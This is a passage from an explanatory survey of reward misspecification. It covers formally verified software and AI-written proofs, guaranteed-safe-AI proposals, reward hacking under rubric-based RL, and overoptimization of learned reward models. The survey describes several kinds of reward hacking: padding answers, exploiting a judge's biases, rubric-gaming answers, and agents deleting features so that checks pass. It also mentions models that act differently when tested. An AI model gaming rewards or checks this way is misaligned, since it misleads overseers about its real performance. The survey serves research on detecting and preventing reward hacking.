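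In a US military research programme called HACMS, professional hackers attacked Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, a verified operating system kernel, to keep parts of its software separate. The hackers started with access to one part and had six weeks, but they could not break out and interfere with the rest. The proved property, isolation, was very close to what the defenders wanted. The result is still limited evidence, because a different team might have found a route that the proofs did not cover.

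Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that CompCert and seL4 both had bugs despite extensive peer review. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, so one mistake in a definition or in the machine model can undermine it. Keles would like people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This matters more now that AI systems write most new proofs. Readers could once assume that researchers who had spent years on a proof had chosen a meaningful property, but a model can prove a trivial one in minutes.

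### No crashes in 123 libraries

Proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

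The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the library. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into formal specifications. For each one, Claude had to prove that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The Rocq kernel checked the proofs.

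A proof can't miss a crash merely because the input that triggers it is rare, as fuzzing can. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. The proofs come to about 180 million lines. The kernel checks them, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to check the specifications and models the proofs rely on.

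Those specifications cover only the chosen test programs, not every way of calling a library. They also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor and a version of Linux that behave as the researchers modelled them. The proofs are about compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but Keles points out that the models of the processor and Linux still need checking.

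Most importantly, a proof that a library never crashes covers only a small part of what people want from it. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash. An agent rewarded only for finishing the proof could delete a troublesome feature instead of repairing it, as GenProg did when its patches only had to pass tests. The proof would not reveal the loss, so developers still need ordinary tests of what the library does.

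The same project included a stronger kind of proof. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. A program that returned blank data would fail this specification. But the proof was possible only because engineers had already agreed on the correct output and described it in detail, which they haven't done for most software.

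### Could AI systems have guarantees like these?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

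Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it detects a test, or might contain a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find. Conditions also change after testing, partly because of the AI systems themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, though bridge engineers know what a bridge is supposed to do and which loads it has to carry.

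The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification. A rule that the system must never cause harm to a person, for example, needs formal definitions of "harm" and "cause", and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general. They also list the gap between specified and intended goals among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI. Keles argues that even for ordinary software, "correct" becomes harder to define the closer the software gets to its users. Mathematics can describe the simple interface of an engine or a database, but there is no formula for a comfortable car seat or a good user interface. Keles considers it hopeless to verify user-facing software as a whole.

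Dalrymple and colleagues reply that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, and that developers can often define harm for one use. If no single definition is good enough, the verifier could apply several, or a range of definitions weighted by probability. They add that the specification only has to cover safety, which is usually much simpler than everything a user wants. For example, a hospital could specify the maximum dose that an automatic pump may deliver, even though nobody can formalize good medical care.

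This last reply is the most convincing, and it fits the evidence from software, where the proofs that withstood attack covered limited properties such as isolation. Using several definitions helps less if they all omit the same thing, and definitions learned from data may have the same kinds of errors as reward models. A narrow specification also leaves everything outside it unprotected, so the pump could stay below the maximum dose and still give a patient far too little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that an optimizer will sacrifice something the specification omits if it can gain by doing so.

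The world model may be an even bigger obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to include every possible effect that matters to the safety specification. Where the designers are uncertain, they should make the model pessimistic if they can, so that it allows for anything that might happen. For example, a warehouse robot that can't see behind a shelf would have to assume someone is standing there. This protects against many errors, but a model that is too pessimistic would rule out almost everything useful. The verified distributed systems failed because of wrong assumptions about networks and file systems, which engineers understand far better than they understand people or economies. A capable optimizer would make such mistakes more harmful, because the plans that look best in the model may be the ones where the model is wrong.

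## How do optimizers exploit natural-language rubrics?

Developers often use rubrics for goals that nobody can state formally, such as clear medical advice or a persuasive essay. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among the production models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria in training.

### From criteria to a reward

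Usually each prompt has its own rubric, in which every criterion k has a weight wₖ. The judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, recording gₖ = 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = Σₖ wₖgₖ / Σₖ wₖ.

Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it. Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the judge grades two answers:

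| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends resting the ankle | 3 | yes | yes |
| Lists signs that need a doctor | 3 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to use ice and compression | 3 | no | yes |
| Makes no false medical claims | 1 | yes | no |

The short answer scores 7/10 and the long one 9/10, so training favours the long answer despite its false claim. If the last criterion were weighted 4, the short answer would win by 10/13 to 9/13. A careless judge could also miss the false claim and give the long answer full marks.

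### Undeserved credit from the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's mistakes separately from the rubric's omissions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked each judge against a panel of three frontier models that applied the same rubrics but never supplied rewards. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts in similar studies agreed with each other.

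Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This rate somewhat overstates exploitation. A judge is most likely to change its verdict on borderline criteria, where it is also most likely to be wrong, so some of these errors would appear without any optimization. The rate's increase under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation. The increase was about as large when the researchers trained models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

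The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell back to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

The judges made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as when it explained how to use ice but not compression. They gave credit for content that was only implied, such as inferring advice to rest from advice to use crutches. And they accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and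 throughout training. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should prevent some of the partial-credit mistakes. The others are harder to prevent by rewriting the rubric, because they depend on how strictly the judge reads the answer.

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is too expensive for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper warning sign. They showed the trained model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to give such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's scores gave no such signal. But the method compares the model only with answers guided by the rubric, so it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

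### Padding

Even the strong judge didn't prevent that second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
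|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These ratings aren't a neutral measure of quality, because the models were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. A patient who wanted every possible cause of a symptom might have chosen differently. But differences in preference don't easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

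The rubrics' weighting may explain why this happened. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. An added sentence can meet an inclusion criterion and will rarely undo one the answer already meets. Under the sprained-ankle rubric, suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a three-point criterion and a 20% chance of introducing the answer's first false claim, which loses one point. On average the sentence gains 0.3 points and loses 0.2, so adding it raises the expected score even though it is twice as likely to be false as useful. Further false claims lose no more points, because the criterion has already failed.

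The trained model's behaviour fits this account. Its answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of criteria it met for including something rose from 28% to 42%, while its rate of avoiding faults fell from 52% to 50%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%, which a model can provide with a stock sentence. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims, and the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether giving faults more weight would have stopped the padding.

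Results on HealthBench are consistent with this. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the original test prompts. The prompts differ in other ways too, so the extra weight on faults may not explain the smaller drop. The model's HealthBench score rose during the same training, so a benchmark built from rubrics can fail to detect a decline caused by training on rubrics.

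A stronger judge reduced the damage. In scores from one of the three frontier models, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31.

### Which biases does training find?

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases and watched a 4-billion-parameter model discover them. The reward was

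rubric score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers tried each one on instruction-following and medical tasks, and used the rubric score without the bonus as the reference. The bonus was large, since they counted any answer with a rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

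The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. The step at which this began varied widely:

| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | step 460 |
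| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | step 478 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. When it is near or above 1, rewarding good answers also tends to preserve the feature or make it more common. Self-praise was much less common in good answers, so learning to write better answers made it rarer, and the model took longer to learn that self-praise raised its reward. Six runs with one small model can't establish a general law, but they suggest that training may first exploit the biases that are hardest to notice early because they favor features common in good answers.

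Once exploitation began, most of the features spread quickly, but the layout did not. Qwen3-4B, the model being trained, could produce the layout only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast the layout spread. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two settings without exploitation, the model produced the feature too rarely to learn that it earned the bonus. Longer training might have changed that.

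Exploitation also damaged the model's abilities. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Training without an added bias raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The harm didn't show up on some general benchmarks. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored slightly higher than the original on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge may favor some of the same habits.

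### Rubrics that reward an impossible answer

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt is slow, so developers often have a language model do it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested whether such rubrics reward honesty when a question has no supportable answer. Each of its 169 tasks has a small set of documents and a question they can't settle. A certificate, which the model writing the rubric never sees, lists what an honest answer must and must not claim.

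One task was to give a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. According to the documents, no trials of prevention existed. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, apparently confusing a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. An attacking model that could read the rubric answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the documents gave no basis for a probability scored 36.

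Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer broke the certificate and still scored at least as high as the honest one. They had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. The attacker exploited 8–15% of the rubrics written by frontier models, 17–18% of those by mid-tier models, and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, a small model.

The researchers then took 45 harder tasks and told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming. The exploit rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and that was before correcting for the three comparisons. Whether a rubric could be exploited also depended partly on luck, since when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, the attacker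 exploited some but not all of the six on 27 tasks.

The attacker exploited none of the rubrics that the researchers based on the certificates. This is limited evidence of the rubrics' robustness, because the same certificates decided which answers counted as dishonest. Still, it suggests that natural language can express the right criteria for these tasks, and that the difficulty is noticing them.

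The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model verifies the exploits. With the rubrics, answers and scores held fixed, one verifying model found exploits on 33% of the hard tasks, another on 67% and a third on 76%. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst rubric writers on the 150 tasks. The attack also differs from training, because the attacker could read the rubric but wrote only one answer. A model in training usually can't see the rubric, but it can learn from the scores of thousands of attempts.

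### Are rubrics better than reward models?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make a theoretical case for rubrics that can distinguish an excellent answer from a good one. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount proportional to

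e^(u/β).

At β = 0.1, the KL divergence is about 1.3 nats, and the top-scoring tenth of the original answers makes up 63% of the new policy's output. At β = 0.05, the divergence is 2.0 nats and the share is 86%. As optimization pressure grows, mistakes in ranking poor answers therefore matter less and mistakes in ranking the best ones matter more. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a score which ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can perform almost as well as possible. If the score is wrong only about the very best answers, performance looks acceptable at first and then collapses.

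The calculation assumes that an answer's score depends only on its true quality. Padding breaks this assumption because a long answer can outscore an equally good short one.

Ordinary rubrics are weak at telling strong answers apart, since those answers tend to get the same score. In one medical example, two answers recognized a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and revised the rubric, adding a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging, among other changes. Under the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

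Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics and compared it with models trained on learned reward models. The win rate below is against a stronger model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Source of reward, medical questions | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Reward model, trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
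| Reward model, trained on those and a stronger model's answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics revised using varied, strong answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The original rubrics did no better than the reward models, so the advantage came from the revisions. In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. Those trained on the revised rubrics also overoptimized, but much later. Even the revised rubrics identified the better of two strong answers less than half the time, with ties counted as mistakes.

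The comparison was also unequal. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and a smaller version applied them, while the reward model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on only about 5,000 to 10,000 pairs of answers. Other researchers have trained reward models on millions of pairs. The result is most relevant to specialist fields, where large sets of these pairs are hard to obtain.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklist rubrics with two highly rated reward models. The researchers wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and scored answers with a 72-billion-parameter judge, plus small programs for requirements that code can test, such as including a given word. Checklists improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, while each reward model made it worse on at least one. The original model scored 71.4% on FollowBench,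 which tests whether answers satisfy every constraint in a request. Checklists raised this to 75.3%, and the reward models lowered it to 69.5% and 70.4%.

The title overstates the result, though. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, training with Skywork, one of the reward models, raised the win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while training with checklists raised it to 36.2%. Checklists were also much worse at recognizing safe answers. The experiment applied little optimization pressure. The researchers scored pairs of answers from the starting model and trained on those fixed pairs, so the model could not search for answers that would fool the judge.

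*AutoRule* (2025) provides some evidence that explicit rules hold up over longer training. Two of its three baselines began to decline after step 52, while the model trained with explicit rules kept its high win rate. The third baseline also held up on prompts like those used in training, so rules weren't the only way to prevent the decline.

### Broad principles or specific criteria?

A constitution is a set of principles that applies to every prompt, unlike a rubric, which can be tailored to one. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how little a constitution needs to contain. They trained models on feedback from an AI system that followed a single principle, roughly that the assistant should do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized well and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power.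 More detailed constitutions still gave better control over particular kinds of harm.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that a model will interpret a vague principle such as "good for humanity" using its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release.

Specific criteria make the judge's work easier. In the checklist experiments, a judge without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a jumble of several languages. When the same model had a checklist that covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was complete, it gave them 95 and 0. Checklists also beat a rubric of four general qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, on most of the benchmarks. Shan and Shao cite evidence that larger judges can work with less precise rubrics, so the advantage may shrink as judges improve.

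Training on specific rules doesn't reliably extend to rules it leaves out. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about a seven-clause charter, then fine-tuned them on examples covering five of the clauses. On those five, models showed the highest compliance the test could measure, whether or not they had seen the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

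Explaining the reasons for rules might help a model apply them more widely, but the evidence is mixed. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models on the same five rules with and without a stated reason, then rewarded them for breaking the rules. The reason made little difference, but it was an unusual one that justified rules such as avoiding harm by their benefit to America. They cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

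Most of this evidence favours specific criteria for whatever the rubric's author can foresee and a broad criterion for the rest. The checklist researchers adopted this combination after their early models began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. They gave every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and suit its context. This requirement targets the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it depends on the judge to recognize excess. Researchers have also tried revising rubrics during training and using a method called rubric dropout.

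## How much optimization can a learned reward model take?

Developers can look for gaps in a rubric by reading it. A reward model consists of weights fitted to people's choices, with no written criteria to read, so developers mostly find its gaps by optimizing against it.

### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training then makes people's choices as probable as possible, as described earlier. In practice this means lowering a loss, which for a preferred answer scoring r₁ and a rejected one scoring r₂ is

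loss = ln(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer is two points ahead, and 2.13 when it is two points behind.

This formula involves only answers that somebody compared. The model has to extrapolate to all other answers, and an optimizer selects whichever ones score highest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then trained each copy as a reward model five times on the same human comparisons. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 large models were about equally accurate, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than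 half the time.

Some of those summaries were presumably about equally good. But the models' rankings also diverged further as a policy trained against one of them. When two models rank the same summaries in opposite orders, at least one is wrong, so the growing disagreement is a sign that optimization was moving towards summaries the models score less reliably.

### The gold score rises, then falls

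The founding experiment on how far this can go is the one in which Gao and colleagues optimized against small proxies and measured the results with a larger "gold" reward model. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold score R then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

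Here α is roughly how fast optimization improves the answers at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors lower the score. Both values depend on the optimizer and the reward model.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25. Reaching it takes d² = 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The score then falls slowly as samples are added, because each extra nat requires nearly three times as many. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and the whole gain is lost only at about 200 billion. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would move to 200 billion samples, far more than anyone would draw.

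Reinforcement learning can reach large divergences with much less computation, so its peak matters more in practice. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, d is about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope, but Gao and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

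"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proposed its best-of-n formula using only results up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, then extended the experiment to 60,000 samples. The formula predicted the new scores well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can look very different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy rated "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top-rated answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer saying that a pothole is a structural weakness that lets water in, which had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model also made errors, which the experiment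 counted as truth.

### What makes the peak come later

Larger reward models held up better. As the number of parameters grew, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance (a loss of 0.693). Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The repetition did not improve the gold score either. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstand about the same amount of optimization, whether that loss comes from model size or from data. If that is right, a developer could use held-out loss to estimate a reward model's robustness before optimizing against it.

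The size of the policy made little difference to how much optimization the reward model could take. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

The KL penalty's only effect on the gold score was to make it level off sooner. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may depend heavily on their training settings.

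### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. It is the limit on gains given earlier, σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2fM)}), where M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence budget in nats and f is the fraction of answers relevant to each prompt. They treat the budget and the data separately in the proof.

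The first limit comes from the divergence budget. An information-theoretic inequality shows that a policy K nats from the starting policy can gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive number t. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Roughly speaking, K nats are enough to choose among e^K samples, and the best of N normally distributed values is about σ√(2 ln N) above average.

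The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2fM of these are relevant to any one prompt. The answers' true values are independent in the theory, so the comparisons give no information about any other answer. So even a perfect learner can do no better than to pick the best of those 2fM answers, which gains about σ√(2 ln(2fM)).

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come close to this limit. People can compare every pair among √(2M) answers in at most M comparisons, which gives a complete ranking. For large datasets and budgets, a policy that chooses the highest-ranked relevant answer then gains at least about 70% of the limit.

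The data limit depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number raises the limit by a factor of only about √2. If every answer in the data is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A thousandfold increase in data justifies only about 7 more nats of optimization.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in ln M fitted about as well, at 99.0%, while lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage when the labels had no noise.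 With realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, the two fitted about equally well.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The true scores weren't normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined. Real reward models also generalize between similar answers, which the theory rules out, so developers may get more from each comparison than the limit allows. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

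### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the rule given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by an amount proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

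r(y) = λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant for the prompt.

Any policy therefore implies a reward for every answer. DPO puts these implied rewards into the comparison loss and adjusts the policy to lower that loss. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on differences between rewards.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven strengths of KL penalty, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after seeing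 only a quarter of the data, then got worse with further training. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

The cause is the same lack of information that affects reward models. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the starting policy gives equal probability. Two people compare A with B and disagree. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. It is the same whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each 1% and puts the remaining 98% on C, which nobody has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison in a toy environment, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

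Larger models were less affected, and the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, so the models were exploiting more than verbosity. The usual training statistics were also poor indicators of overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted people's choices was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

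### Averaging several reward models

If reward models trained on the same data give an unfamiliar answer different scores, a developer could treat the difference as a warning. Suppose five reward models each give a good answer 1, while a bad answer gets 10 from one faulty model and 0 from the other four. Averaging the scores would rank the bad answer higher, by 2 to 1, but using the lowest score would rank the good answer higher, by 1 to 0.

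Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a setting like Gao and colleagues', but made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the scores of five reward models by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. With best-of-n, the lowest score and the penalized average did not lead to overoptimization within 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

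Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on real human preferences. They found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, answers selected with a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Five reward models built on the same pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Overoptimization was also rarest with separate pretraining, but it still occurred.

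The exploits that remained were ones that all five reward models scored too highly, so taking the lowest score couldn't prevent them. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers ended up as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, even though people had preferred only slightly longer ones. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

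Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much shared errors cost. If J evaluators have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. In one of their tests, a panel of four was worth only about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth no more than 1.8. The real figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned evaluator, whose own mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares.

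They also proved that analyzing the panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator overrates lists by three points, the scores are the same as if lists really were three points better. A developer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer, to tell the two cases apart.

In another test, Afrin and Shihab had five evaluators score 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10% of the problems, about 3 points more than using a single evaluator. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37% of the problems. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these gains may not carry over to stronger models.

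With longer training, a policy can also learn to exploit a panel of evaluators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

Researchers are still developing the idea. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to the rewards implied by several DPO policies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) avoids the extra computation of an ensemble by having one reward model predict a range of scores, where a wide range indicates uncertainty. Standard guarantees for such ranges assume that new answers resemble the ones used for calibration, but optimization changes the answers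 a policy produces.

### When human approval is the target

Researchers can use a gold reward model to measure how far a proxy has drifted from the gold model's labels, but not to check whether those labels were right. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

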